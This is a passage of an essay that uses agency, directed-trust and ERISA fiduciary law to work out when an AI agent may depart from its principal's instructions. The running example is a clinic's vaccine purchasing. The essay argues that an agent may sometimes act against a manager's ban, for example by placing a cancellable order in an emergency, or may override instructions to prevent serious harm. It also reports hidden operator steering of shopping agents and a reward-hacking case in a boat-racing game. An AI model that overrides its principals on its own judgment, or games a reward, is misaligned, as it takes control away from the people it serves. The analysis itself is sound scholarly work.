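If a reply probably won't arrive in time, the agent can look for a holding step, which keeps the principal's options open at little cost. A Thomson Reuters textbook describes *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874), in which a horse arrived at a station with nobody to collect it. The stationmaster sent it to a nearby stable, and the railway company recovered the stable's charges from the owner. Leaving the horse on the platform would have been absurd, but the stationmaster had no good reason to sell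 it either. The dealers in *Prager* could have taken a holding step by leaving the furs in storage.

The clinic's AI agent might ask T to reserve the doses, or place an order that it can cancel free of charge. It would first have to check that it can undo the step. A free reservation may turn into a purchase at midnight, and a cancellation policy may exclude refrigerated goods. Some effects are hard to reverse even if the clinic gets its money back. If the clinic has promised S not to order from anyone else, placing the order might break that promise even if the agent later cancels it.

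The agent should undo the holding step once it is no longer needed. Putney, in *Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, writes that an agent's unusual authority "ends with the emergency". If S finds an unaffected batch an hour later, the AI agent should release T's doses rather than keep them in case they prove useful.

### The last stock sells out within the hour

Suppose S announces the recall at 4 p.m. on Thursday and has no other doses until the following week. T has the only other 300 doses available, at $38 each, and expects to sell them by 5 p.m. The manager is on a flight until 9 p.m. and has not lifted the ban on other suppliers.

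The AI agent should first check whether anyone else can answer. Its principal is the clinic, so a deputy in charge of purchasing could lift the ban. The finance director probably couldn't, unless the clinic has given that person a say over suppliers as well as budgets. The agent should telephone if it can, or ask the front desk to find someone, rather than send a third email when the first two haven't been read.

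The agent should also check that it really has only an hour. Sellers often tell customers that stock is running out, and T benefits if the clinic hurries. Indiana's statute protects a trustee who mistakenly believes there is an emergency, but only if that belief was reasonable. A countdown on T's website is poor evidence of a shortage, so the agent could ask T for its stock figures and find out whether other distributors have also sold out.

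If T will hold the doses until 10 p.m. without charge or obligation, the AI agent should accept. "Use no other supplier" most naturally means not buying from anyone else, and a reservation is not a purchase. The agent should not accept if it has reason to think that even contacting T would cause trouble, for example because the clinic is in a legal dispute with T.

Suppose T will accept only an order, but allows free cancellation until noon on Friday and takes no payment before then. Placing the order would be a departure, because the manager forbade it. But nobody with authority can be reached, the doses will otherwise be gone, and the price is under the cap. A human purchasing clerk who placed the order for the clinic's sake would have quite a good defence. The AI agent could reasonably do the same if it has no sign that the manager meant the ban to cover shortages, or that an order would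 break a promise to S. It should tell the manager at once, and cancel before noon on Friday if it still has no answer, so that the manager's silence does not commit the clinic to anything.

A final sale is much harder to justify. The agent would be spending $11,400 that the clinic can't get back, with a supplier the manager had ruled out for reasons the agent can only partly guess. If it doesn't buy, the clinic will probably have to postpone its vaccination day by a week. That would annoy patients and staff, but it is not clearly worse than paying for vaccine the manager may refuse to use. The agent should let the doses go and use the hour to find out when S can deliver, so that the manager has a new date to consider at 9 p.m. Sometimes the manager will land and ask why the agent didn't buy the doses.

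The answer could change if Monday's patients had been exposed to measles, because the vaccine protects people after exposure only if they get it within about three days. A week's delay would then defeat the purpose completely, and some patients might become seriously ill. The loss of $11,400 would be small by comparison. If the AI agent had tried the clinic's doctors as well as its managers and reached nobody, it would have a strong case for buying, provided T's current batch was safe.

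The manager could have avoided most of this difficulty before boarding by adding a sentence to the instruction, such as "If S can't deliver and you can't reach anyone, spend up to $12,000 with any licensed supplier except T."

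## Following directions from someone who holds the power to direct

The clinic manager can lift the ban on other suppliers because the manager imposed it. If the clinic's owner had imposed it, the manager's permission might not be valid, and the AI agent would have to know which decisions the owner had left to the manager. The agent would also need a rule for directions that are within the manager's power but look harmful or dishonest.

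Trust law has detailed rules on following directions in directed trusts. In these trusts, the trustee holds the property and carries out transactions, but the settlor gives a trust director the power to make some of the decisions.

People split control of a trust mostly for practical reasons. *Directed Trusts* (Nenno, 2020) describes clients who put shares of the family company into a trust but want to keep deciding when to sell them, and families who would rather rely on their own money manager than on the trustee's. They also expect a trustee that makes fewer decisions to charge less. *Who's the Boss?* (Ferges, Dibble and colleagues) adds that some trustees are reluctant to take on a family company because they normally have to diversify and may be sued if the company fails.

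Some directors can give orders, some can approve or veto what the trustee proposes, and some can rewrite the trust's terms. If the director only has a veto, the trustee must still use ordinary care in choosing what to propose.

### When must the trustee refuse?

In *Making Directed Trusts Work*, Morley and Sitkoff (2018) imagine a director who orders the trustee to sell trust property to the director's spouse at a bargain price. In most states the director owes duties of loyalty and care to the beneficiaries, and this sale would breach them. State laws differ on whether the trustee must refuse.

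Section 185 of the Restatement (Second) of Trusts sets the strictest standard for trustees. The trustee must obey a direction unless it violates the trust's terms or "is a violation of a fiduciary duty" that the director owes. Under that wording, any breach of the director's duty triggers the exception, whether or not the trustee knew about it. A careful trustee therefore has to examine every direction, and must refuse to sell to the spouse. The Restatement (Third) is slightly less strict, requiring trustees to refuse if they know or have "reason to believe" that the direction violates a fiduciary duty.

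Section 808(b) of the Uniform Trust Code sets a higher threshold for refusing. The trustee must obey unless the direction is "manifestly contrary to the terms of the trust" or the trustee knows, and does not merely suspect, that giving it would be "a serious breach of a fiduciary duty" by the director. A trustee who knows about the marriage and the low price would have to refuse if the discount is large enough to make the breach serious.

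Section 9 of the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model law from 2017, raises the threshold again. The trustee must take "reasonable action to comply", except "to the extent that by complying the trustee would engage in willful misconduct". The Act doesn't define willful misconduct, but Delaware, which pioneered the standard, defines it as "intentional wrongdoing, not mere negligence, gross negligence or recklessness". Wrongdoing in that definition means malicious conduct, or conduct designed to defraud or to seek an unconscionable advantage.

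Lawyers disagree about whether a trustee who knowingly signs the property over to the spouse is guilty of willful misconduct. Nenno quotes Jane Ditelberg, who thinks that under the Delaware and Illinois statutes the trustee should carry out the sale. In her view, a trustee who deliberately sold the wrong asset would be guilty of willful misconduct, but a corrupt decision is the director's misconduct alone. The official comments to the Uniform Directed Trust Act, which appear in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Maine Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2019), instead apply the standard to the trustee's decision whether to comply. Under that reading, a trustee who signs knowing that the sale will cheat the beneficiaries seems fairly clearly guilty. But the drafters left the definition of willful misconduct to the courts because directed trusts vary so much.

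Some states remove the trustee's liability altogether. In Alaska, a trustee who must follow an adviser's directions is not liable for the consequences "regardless of the information available to the trustee". South Dakota's statute protects the trustee even if the adviser was "acting beyond the trust advisor's scope of authority". Read literally, these statutes would let the trustee hand over the property knowing exactly what was happening, and the beneficiaries could sue only the adviser.

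Some statutes purport to relieve a trustee of all liability for an adviser's investment decisions, but Morley and Sitkoff doubt that courts will read them literally. They cite a federal appeals court that held in 2017 that a trustee always has a duty to ensure prudent investment, despite such a statute.

### Why the drafters chose a low duty

Morley and Sitkoff, the reporter and chair of the committee that drafted the Uniform Directed Trust Act, write that section 808(b) of the Uniform Trust Code had failed. The committee could not find any state that had legislated specifically on directed trusts and chosen that section's standard, and many states that had adopted the rest of the Code had replaced the section. This is good evidence that section 808(b) was unpopular, but weaker evidence that it was bad for beneficiaries, because settlors and trust companies can take their business to a state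 with lenient rules, and beneficiaries usually have no say.

A better argument is that a trustee who has to look for breaches must repeat much of the director's work. The Uniform Trust Code's official comment called this "minimal oversight responsibility", but trust and investment officers told Nenno that reviewing someone else's decisions would be far harder than making them. Nenno is counsel at a trust company, and these officers have an interest in lighter duties. Still, a bank that re-examines every investment will presumably charge for it, so the settlor will pay twice for the same decision.

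Supporters of the no-liability statutes argue that whoever holds the power should bear the duty. They reason that the settlor could have made the director the sole trustee, so the beneficiaries lose nothing if the actual trustee has no duty. The committee answered that the settlor had instead kept a trustee at the centre of the trust, and that trustees have traditionally been accountable to beneficiaries in some way. The committee also feared that judges would invent duties for a trustee who had none, so a small but explicit duty might protect trustees better. Delaware already had such a duty, and directed trusts had still become popular there.

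The terms of a trust can raise the trustee's duty above the willful misconduct standard but cannot lower it below that standard. Pension fiduciaries are subject to a stricter statute. According to Nenno, 13 states had enacted the Act by September 2020.

The trustee's low duty, which is to avoid willful misconduct, is easier to defend because under section 8 of the Act the director owes the beneficiaries the same duties as a trustee in a similar position. The beneficiaries have slightly more protection than in an ordinary trust because the trustee's duty is added to the director's.

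The trustee must also carry out directions properly. If a director who controls investments tells the trustee to buy some shares, the trustee doesn't need to judge whether they suit the portfolio. But it must buy them within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, without taking a profit for itself.

Before following a direction, the trustee must take reasonable care to check that it is within the director's power. If it isn't, the trustee should not comply, even if the direction is sensible. A spoken direction is also not enough if the trust's terms require a written one.

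### Sharing facts, and keeping quiet

Section 10 of the Act requires the trustee and the director to give each other information that is reasonably related to both their jobs, even if nobody asks for it. The comments illustrate this with *Shelton v. Tamposi*, a New Hampshire case in which a trustee controlled payments to beneficiaries but other people controlled the investments. The trustee could not sell investments to raise cash for a payment, and sued. According to Ferges and colleagues, the state's Supreme Court sided with the investment directors. Under section 10, the trustee would have had to tell the directors how much cash the payments required, and the directors would have had to explain how their investments affected the cash available.

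Section 11 limits this. Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, the trustee has no duty to monitor the director, or to inform or advise anyone about an instance in which the trustee "might have acted differently than the director". A trustee who voluntarily gives one warning does not take on a duty to keep giving them.

Section 11 and the state laws it follows are a response to a Virginia case. In *Rollins v. Branch Banking Trust* (2001), Judge Apgar considered two family trusts from 1977 that consisted mainly of shares in Tultex, a textile company. When the trustee sold the shares in 1997, they were worth a twentieth of their highest value. The beneficiaries sued for $25 million, alleging that the trustee had discussed investments with the people who set up the trusts but had not communicated with the beneficiaries.

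Under the trusts' terms, only the beneficiaries could make investment decisions. Apgar therefore rejected the claim that the trustee should have diversified, since nobody can be liable for a decision they had no power to make. But the trustee still had to tell the beneficiaries what it knew that affected their interests, and could not rid itself of this "duty to warn". The beneficiaries could also pursue a claim that the trustee had been slow to carry out their order to sell.

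Morley and Sitkoff overstate the ruling when they say the court held the trustee liable for failing to inform the beneficiaries about the risks of an investment director's choices. Apgar was deciding a demurrer, an early challenge in which the court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling only let the claim go ahead. The beneficiaries themselves also held the power to direct, so the claim was that the trustee left the decision-makers uninformed, not that it failed to report a decision-maker to someone else. On the same facts, section 10 might still require the trustee to tell the beneficiaries what the shares were worth, though under section 11 it would not have to advise them to sell.

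Virginia's legislature went further. Troutman's *Virginia Will Become Friendlier to Trustees on July 1, 2012* reports that a directed trustee there would no longer have to warn beneficiaries that it disagreed with a director, and would have to give the director only material facts that the director had requested in writing.

One objection to these rules is that they let a trustee stay silent about a danger it knows of. Suppose a director moves a whole trust fund into a company, and the trustee knows from the company's accounts that it is failing. Section 11 lets the trustee process the purchase without telling the beneficiaries. Morley and Sitkoff reply that a duty to warn could become "a backdoor for undoing the limitation" in section 9. A trustee liable for failing to warn would have to evaluate every decision, which is the work the settlor gave to someone else. The trustee must still send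 any regular reports the law requires and answer beneficiaries' reasonable questions.

This is a good reply when the trustee merely disagrees. Banks would otherwise protect themselves by sending warnings about every risky investment, and beneficiaries would soon stop reading the warnings. The reply is much weaker when the trustee already knows that the director is stealing, because telling the beneficiaries requires no monitoring. Their main remedy is to sue the director, and they can't do that if they suspect nothing.

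The traditional rule for co-trustees, who share the office of trustee, is stricter. A co-trustee who knows that another is committing a breach must take reasonable steps to prevent it, even in matters outside their own role. This rule is the better model for an AI agent that discovers dishonesty. Human trustees want to avoid unpaid supervision and lawsuits, but those reasons don't apply to an AI agent, which can send a message with little effort. It should report what it found, such as two prices and a name on an invoice, and leave the accusation to someone who can investigate.

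### Zoo, Inc.

The same problem arises when employees take orders from a superior. In DeMott's example of an imaginary company, Zoo, Inc., an employee may not override a superior's business judgment unless the superior is self-dealing. Refusing to act is easier to justify than acting.

Suppose the superior tells the employee to buy a giraffe that the zoo can barely afford. The employee may think this foolish, and can say so, but the company has put the superior in charge of such decisions. Now suppose the superior secretly owns the giraffe. The employee works for the company, not for the superior personally, and the company did not give the superior power over purchases for the superior's own profit. The employee has good reason to hold off on the purchase and tell someone more senior.

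Buying a different giraffe would be a much bigger step than holding off, because the company would then own a giraffe that nobody in charge chose. If the employee only holds off, the company keeps its money and can still buy the first giraffe next week. Similarly, a trustee in a directed trust who rightly refuses to sell a house to the director's spouse does not gain the power to sell it to someone else. But holding off is not always harmless. If the seller will accept only an immediate answer, an employee who waits has in effect made the decision for the company.

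### Developers, operators and users

An AI agent is in some ways like a directed trustee. The developer, which trained the model, sets general limits on what it may do, somewhat as a settlor writes the terms of a trust. The operator, which builds the model into a product, directs it within those limits. The user benefits from the work, like a beneficiary, and also gives instructions, as the beneficiaries did in *Rollins*. Developers already publish rules that rank the instructions from these parties.

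The comparison with a trustee is useful because it separates whether someone has the power to make a decision from whether the decision is good. If the operator of a cooking app tells the agent to discuss only food, the agent can comply without knowing why, just as a trustee directed to buy shares can do so without judging the portfolio.

The comparison fails on loyalty, because a trust director normally has to act in the beneficiaries' interests, while an operator usually has its own business to run. The shopping agent that chose a $450 offer over a $425 one because of its provider's deal with the seller was still helpful in the ordinary sense, since it found the right item within the user's limit. Riedl and Desai argue that loyalty requires more, because the principal should get the benefit of the agent's work.

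They point out that an operator can give such an instruction in the system prompt, text that the model receives along with the user's request and generally prioritizes over it. The user may never see this text. A shop's own assistant that refuses to discuss a competitor's product is serving the seller it represents. But an agent that a platform offers to help people shop is working partly for the platform if it has a hidden preference for certain sellers.

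Developers can cause the same problem. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent looking for a phonograph passes over the cheapest seller because another has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent learned in training. The user might share those values but did not ask to pay extra for them.

The standards for directed trusts work poorly for the $450 purchase. Under section 185, the agent should refuse the operator's instruction, but only if the operator owed the user a fiduciary duty. Even if it did, an overcharge of $25 might not be a "serious breach" under section 808(b), and it is hard to call it an unconscionable advantage under Delaware's definition of willful misconduct. Yet if the agent did this on a million purchases, its users would pay an extra $25 million. A high threshold for refusing would permit small, hidden overcharges, which are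 probably the easiest kind for a dishonest operator to get away with.

Ferges and colleagues worry about directed trusts in which neither the director nor the trustee is accountable as a fiduciary, and ask whether such an arrangement is a trust at all. This could easily be the normal arrangement with AI agents, because the operator may owe the user no duty of loyalty and the agent cannot pay damages. A developer who copies the low duty of a directed trustee without the high duty of a trust director leaves out the part meant to protect the beneficiary.

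Developers are also poor stand-ins for settlors. Someone who sets up a family trust is usually giving property away and may be dead by the time a dispute arises. A developer is selling a service, can change its rules at any time, and is sometimes also the operator.

A better rule would let operators restrict an AI agent without giving a reason, but not use it against the user whose task it has accepted. An operator could limit the agent to ten shops, but could not have it pick the more expensive of two identical items while the user believes it is looking for the best price. At a minimum, the agent should tell the user about the $425 offer and the provider's deal. The user might still choose the $450 seller, perhaps because it has a better returns policy.

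### An order from outside the owner's list

Suppose the clinic's owner gives the AI agent a list of two approved suppliers, S and U, and puts the manager in charge of buying from them. Only the owner can change the list. On Thursday the manager writes, "Get 300 doses from T at $38."

The agent should not place the order. The manager can choose between S and U and decide how much to buy, but has no power to choose T. Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act, that lack of power is decisive regardless of willful misconduct, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the manager is being unwise or dishonest. Sections 185 and 808(b) lead to the same answer, because buying from T is plainly contrary to a list that names only S and U.

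South Dakota's statute would protect a trustee who obeyed anyway, but it would be a bad rule for an AI agent. The owner's list would restrain the manager only if the manager chose to follow it, and anyone who got into the manager's account could send the clinic's money anywhere.

The agent should explain the problem to the manager and ask the owner to approve T. If both S and U have recalled their vaccine, the owner has good reason to say yes, but the recall does not give the manager more power. If nobody can reach the owner in time, the rules on emergencies apply, and the manager's order is useful evidence that the purchase would serve the clinic.

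The list may also be unclear. Suppose T bought U last month, and U's vaccine now comes with T's name on the invoice. An instruction to buy it is not manifestly contrary to the list, so under section 808(b) the agent would probably obey. Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act, the agent would have to take reasonable care to work out whether the list covers the new company. A trustee with reasonable doubt could petition a court, but the agent can message the owner.

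The owner may also have required the manager to give orders through the clinic's purchasing system. In that case, an email in the manager's name is not a valid order, even for vaccine from S. The agent should ask the manager to enter the order in the system, which would also stop some frauds.

Suppose the manager orders 300 doses from U at $52, although S can deliver the same vaccine on the same day at $40. Both suppliers are on the list, so the manager has the power to do this. The agent should mention S's price, since the manager needs it to make the decision. If the manager confirms the order, the agent should place it even though the clinic will pay an extra $3,600, because the manager may have found that U is more reliable.

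The answer changes if the agent finds company records showing that the manager's spouse owns U. A trustee would have to refuse under section 185, and probably under section 808(b), because the clinic would be paying 30% more to the manager's family. Lawyers would disagree about whether the willful misconduct standard requires the trustee to refuse, and under Ditelberg's reasoning the trustee would place the order. The AI agent should hold the order and send the owner the two prices and the ownership record, since the owner may already know about the marriage and have approved the arrangement. A shared surname alone would justify asking a question but not holding the order.

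The agent should not buy from S instead, even though S is cheaper and on the list, because the owner left that choice to the manager. If the Friday deadline is close and the owner has not replied, the agent can ask S to reserve 300 doses free of charge. The owner could still choose either supplier.

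## When a fiduciary's duty overrides the governing document

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) imposes duties on the fiduciaries who run American employers' retirement plans, and a plan's own documents cannot cancel those duties. By contrast, someone who sets up a family trust can usually relax the trustee's duty of care in the trust document. For decades, employees have sued fiduciaries who obeyed plan documents at the employees' expense, and these lawsuits provide a long record of how a legal duty to depart from instructions works in practice.

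### Instructions to hold the company's shares

An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) is a retirement plan that invests mainly in the employer's own shares. Its documents direct the fiduciaries to buy and hold those shares. If the price collapses, employees may lose much of their savings, and some sue the fiduciaries for following the documents. Wiedenbeck writes that these "stock drop" suits were particularly common after share prices fell in 2008.

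The employer has a lot of freedom when it designs the plan. Muir and Stein explain in *Two Hats, One Head, No Heart* that courts treat design decisions like those of a settlor, so fiduciary duties don't apply to them. The people who then run the plan have those duties and must act solely in the interests of its members. The same senior managers may do both jobs.

Section 404(a)(1)(D) of ERISA requires fiduciaries to follow the plan's documents only "insofar as such documents and instruments are consistent with" the statute. The statute also requires prudence, meaning the care and skill of a prudent person running a similar enterprise. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), Justice Breyer wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that prudence "trumps the instructions of a plan document".

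Congress also wanted to encourage ESOPs, so it exempted their fiduciaries from the usual duty to diversify. Employees can't win just by showing that putting so much money into one company was risky. They have to show that holding the shares was imprudent for some other reason, such as that the fiduciaries knew the price was too high.

### *Moench* and the presumption of prudence

Statewide Bancorp, a New Jersey bank holding company, ran an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP). Statewide's shares fell from $18.25 in July 1989 to under 25 cents in May 1991, when it filed for bankruptcy. The ESOP's investment committee was made up of Statewide directors, who knew that regulators had repeatedly warned about the bank's loans but kept putting employees' money into the shares. When some of the bank's staff suggested other investments, the board apparently answered that the plan's original intent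 had been to invest in Statewide.

Charles Moench, a former employee, sued the committee, which argued that the plan had left it no choice. In *Moench v. Robertson* (Greenberg, 1995), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument because the plan required the fund to invest "primarily" in Statewide, not exclusively. The plan's trustee had in fact switched to money market accounts early in 1991. The court also found no sign that the committee had ever met to discuss what the bank's troubles meant for the ESOP.

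The court still had to decide how closely to examine a decision to keep buying the employer's shares. In ordinary trust law, a trustee whose instructions require a particular investment must make it unless doing so is impossible or illegal, or a court approves a departure. A trustee who is only permitted to make the investment must use ordinary care in deciding whether to make it. Greenberg placed the ESOP between the two. He presumed that fiduciaries who bought the employer's shares had acted lawfully, but let employees rebut the presumption with evidence that unanticipated circumstances would make the investment "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes.

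Those words come from the traditional test for equitable deviation, which the court in *Porter* used to decide whether trustees could have permission to depart from the terms. In *Moench*, the court used them to decide whether fiduciaries were liable for failing to depart.

Greenberg introduced the presumption mainly because he thought ESOPs would be pointless if courts second-guessed every purchase. He also noted that fiduciaries who stopped buying out of caution could be sued if the shares then did well. But he thought directors with divided loyalties should get less benefit of the doubt. He ruled for Moench, the employee, and sent the case back to the trial court.

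Other courts made the presumption of prudence much harder to rebut. The Seventh Circuit required employees to show that the company had faced "impending collapse" or dire circumstances that the plan's founder could not have foreseen. According to the law firm Proskauer's account of *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), courts routinely dismissed claims that did not allege such circumstances.

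### The Supreme Court abolishes the presumption

Fifth Third Bancorp, a financial company, matched employees' retirement contributions up to 4% of their pay. The matching money went first into an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) whose terms required it to invest primarily in Fifth Third shares, though employees could then move the money. The shares fell by 74% between July 2007 and September 2009. Former employees alleged that the fiduciaries should have taken newspaper reports about subprime lending as a warning, and that they also knew from inside information that company officers had misled the market.

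Fifth Third argued that an ESOP is meant not only to pay for retirement but also to make employees long-term owners of the company. On that view, buying the shares would defeat that second purpose only if the company was likely to go out of business and leave its employees with nothing to own.

If the purpose of an instruction to hold shares is that people hold shares, following it can hardly ever defeat that purpose, however much money they lose. Breyer answered that the benefits ERISA protects are financial ones, such as retirement income. He added that if the plan's own aims defined the duty of prudence, the duty could never conflict with the plan's documents, and the clause that limits those documents would make little sense.

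Fifth Third also argued that its plan had waived the duty of prudence except in the extraordinary circumstances that would justify equitable deviation. Breyer rejected this too, because ERISA does not let plan documents excuse fiduciaries from the duties it imposes. After the ruling, the presumption no longer applied, and fiduciaries could be liable even if their company was not close to collapse.

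But the Court made two kinds of claim hard to bring. It held that employees generally can't claim that fiduciaries should have known from public information that the shares were overpriced, because a prudent fiduciary may rely on the market price. If the claim rests on inside information, the employees must name an alternative action that securities law allowed and that a prudent fiduciary would not have thought "more likely to harm the fund than to help it".

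Selling before the bad news comes out, the most obvious alternative, is insider trading, and prudence does not require anyone to break the law. Fiduciaries can stop buying or tell the public the truth, but either step may lower the price of the shares the fund already holds. The day after the decision, the law firm Proskauer called it at most a mixed victory for employees' lawyers. Another firm, Alston & Bird (2014), thought the decision arguably made claims at least as hard to plead as before.

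### Why the comparison is so hard to win

Suppose an ESOP holds a million shares priced at $50, and the fiduciaries know the price would be $45 if investors had all the facts. The ESOP buys another 10,000 shares each month. If the fiduciaries stay silent for a year, the ESOP will overpay by $5 on 120,000 shares, or $600,000.

If the truth is certain to come out at the end of the year, the fund will lose $5 million on its original shares whatever the fiduciaries do, and speaking up now saves the $600,000. But an early announcement might frighten investors, and if that permanently lowered the price by an extra dollar, the fund would lose another $1 million on its original shares. And if the company might have quietly fixed the problem, the announcement could cost the fund $5 million it might otherwise have kept. Whether an early announcement helps the fund therefore depends mostly on how investors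 would react and whether the truth would have come out anyway.

Employees usually have to make a plausible case about both before they can demand the company's internal documents. The Supreme Court left unclear how strong that case must be. Katzmann (2018), in *Jander v. Retirement Plans Committee of IBM*, points out that the Court in *Dudenhoeffer* first asks what a prudent fiduciary "would not" have thought, but a page later asks what one "could not have concluded". Under the first wording, employees can win if a typical prudent fiduciary would have seen more good than harm in the alternative. The second seems to defeat their claim if even one prudent fiduciary could have seen more harm than good.

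In *Amgen v. Harris* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had allowed a claim that the drug company Amgen's fiduciaries should have removed its shares from the plan's investment options. It reasoned that any fall in the share price would only remove artificial inflation. The Supreme Court reversed. It said this reasoning might be right, but the complaint had to include facts to support it and had only listed possible actions.

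### IBM's loss-making chip business

IBM began looking for a buyer for its microelectronics business in 2013, when it was on course to lose $700 million a year on it. According to the employees who sued, IBM hid the losses and continued to value the business at about $2 billion. In October 2014, IBM announced that it would pay another company $1.5 billion to take the business. IBM's share price fell by more than $12. The ESOP's fiduciaries included IBM's chief financial officer, chief accounting officer and general counsel.

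The employees' proposed alternatives were disclosing the truth earlier, freezing purchases of IBM shares, or buying financial products to hedge against a fall. The trial judge dismissed the case twice because each alternative might have done more harm than good. The Second Circuit reversed in 2018, holding that the claim was sufficient even under the stricter "could not have concluded" wording. The employees had argued that disclosure was inevitable and that the harm from a hidden fraud grows with time.

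The Supreme Court took the case but did not settle the test. In January 2020, according to SCOTUSblog's *Retirement Plans Committee of IBM v. Jander*, the Court sent the case back for the Second Circuit to decide whether to consider two arguments that the lower courts had not heard: that ERISA does not oblige fiduciaries to use inside information for a plan's benefit, and that a duty to disclose would conflict with securities law. October Three's *Supreme Court sends Jander back to Second Circuit* describes two concurring opinions that differed over whether such disputes belong under securities law or ERISA. The choice matters to employees because securities fraud claims are harder to plead. The trial judge had dismissed a fraud suit by other IBM investors over the same events, partly for lack of a strong inference of fraud.

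The Second Circuit reinstated its ruling, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in November 2020 (SCOTUSblog). But other courts did not become noticeably more receptive to such claims. Employees who sued over unauthorized accounts at Wells Fargo also argued that disclosure was inevitable. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Courts Continue to Dismiss ERISA Stock-Drop Claims Post-Jander* reports that the Eighth Circuit rejected their claim in July 2020, because disclosure before regulators had finished investigating could "spook the market" and cause an outsized fall in the share price. One difference is that in *Jander*, IBM was already trying to sell the business in question, and a sale would reveal its value.

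The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a similar suit against the fiduciaries of a plan at the utility company Edison International, according to Faegre Drinker's *ERISA Litigation Roundup* (2021). In 2022 the Third Circuit, which had created the presumption in *Moench*, rejected a claim that Johnson & Johnson's fiduciaries should have protected employees from a fall in the company's stock price over its baby powder.

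### How often do employees succeed?

There seems to be no systematic count of how many stock-drop suits survived dismissal before and after 2014, so it is hard to say whether abolishing the presumption helped employees. Wiedenbeck writes that under the presumption most disappointed workers got no relief. Yet JD Supra's *Employer Stock in Qualified Plans* describes many successful suits after the 2008 crash, and says that four years after *Dudenhoeffer*, employees were finding it increasingly difficult to keep their suits from being dismissed.

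The two accounts may both be right, because many employees who got past dismissal presumably settled. Groom Law Group's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Trial Court's ERISA Stock Drop Judgment* reports that scores of suits ended before trial, in either a settlement or a ruling for the defendants. Only four suits over publicly traded shares had gone to trial, and the defendants won all four.

After *Dudenhoeffer*, Hodgson Russ' *BP, RadioShack, IBM, and Whole Foods Beat Stock Drop Lawsuits* (2016) listed four companies that had defeated such claims, although IBM's victory did not last. A trial judge dismissed the BP employees' case under the *Moench* presumption. The Supreme Court abolished the presumption while they were appealing, but their case then failed the new test too. In 2018, Katzmann noted the IBM employees' point that no claim of this kind had survived a motion to dismiss since *Amgen*.

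Much of this evidence comes from law firms that advise employers, and the IBM employees had an interest in calling the test impossible to meet, but both sides agreed that few claims survived. The duty to depart from the plan was formally broader after 2014, but employees could rarely enforce it.

Fiduciaries can nevertheless be sued whichever way they decide. Breyer cites two lawsuits over one plan, in which some employees complained that the fiduciaries had kept the company's shares and others that they had sold them. Even a fiduciary who expects to win either case has to pay lawyers. The sensible response is to keep good records of the decision, which Statewide's committee failed to do.

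### Which instructions should a principal be unable to make absolute?

ERISA overrides plan documents to protect employees who did not write them and usually can't change them. This is a good reason for an override, but it doesn't apply to most instructions people give AI agents. If the clinic manager insists on supplier S even if that wastes a week, the clinic loses its own money and time. An AI agent that overrode that instruction for the clinic's financial benefit would be protecting the clinic from its own decision.

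The reason does apply when following an instruction would seriously harm people who depend on the AI agent's work and had no say in the instruction. The manager should not be able to make an AI agent book patients in to receive vaccine that the agent knows S has recalled, however firmly the manager words the order. The manager also should not be able to get around this by defining the agent's purpose as "carrying out the manager's instructions", which restates Fifth Third's argument.

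Employers can still choose to put a retirement plan's money into one company's shares. Similarly, a business could limit an AI agent to its own products, or accept a higher risk of delay to save money, without triggering an override. The override should be reserved for serious harm. If developers extended it to every instruction that leaves someone slightly worse off, businesses would have very little control over their own agents.

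*Dudenhoeffer* should also be used carefully as a model because it decides when a fiduciary is liable for obeying the governing document. It doesn't follow that a fiduciary should depart from the document whenever doing so seems likely to do slightly more good than harm. The stricter wording is safer for an AI agent acting alone. The agent should override an instruction only if no careful person in its position could conclude that overriding it would cause more harm than following it. National Law Review's *Failure to Identify Specific Viable Alternative Action Dooms Stock Drop Claim* reports that five federal appeals courts require employees who sue to name a specific alternative. An AI agent should also have to name one, because it can't compare harms without knowing what it would do instead.

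### The vaccine that may have got warm

Suppose S delivers 300 doses on Friday. On Sunday the AI agent, which also books the clinic's appointments, reads the courier's temperature record and finds that the box spent six hours above the permitted temperature. The manager has told the agent that Monday must go ahead whatever happens, and cannot now be reached.

The AI agent could cancel all 300 appointments. If the vaccine is spoiled, this prevents 300 people from going home wrongly believing they are protected. But if 30 of the patients never rebook, cancelling leaves 30 people unprotected even if the vaccine was fine. Counting only unprotected patients, cancelling is better if the vaccine has more than a 10% chance of being spoiled. If 60 patients would not rebook, that threshold rises to 20%.

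The AI agent doesn't know either number. The sensor may have been on the outside of the box, and the manufacturer may allow short periods of warmth. Some patients may have taken a day off work that they can't take again. The agent can see the danger of going ahead in the temperature record, but it has no similar record of the harm from cancelling, so it could easily assume that going ahead would do more harm.

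The AI agent has a much better alternative than IBM's fiduciaries had. They could not correct the share price without telling the whole market, but the agent can tell the clinic's doctor privately and mark the box "do not use until checked". The doctor can call the manufacturer before the first appointment, and no patient has to hear about it if the doses are fine. The manager can decide to open the clinic on Monday, but should not be able to stop the agent from warning the people who will give the injections.

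## Formal models of complying, asking and departing

Deciding whether to cancel Monday's appointments over a warm box of vaccine meant comparing a few probabilities and harms. Computer scientists have modeled similar choices mathematically, usually with a robot in place of the trustee. These models leave out most of what courts consider, but they show exactly which assumptions a rule about departing from instructions depends on.

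### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what happens in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that people can rarely write one. A promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but the buyer presumably doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas.

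AI designers often state what they want as a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. Reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts and everyday instructions, and also because designers may want something nobody knows how to code. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Some gaps in contracts are deliberate, because the parties expect to renegotiate or expect a court to fill the gap when more is known.

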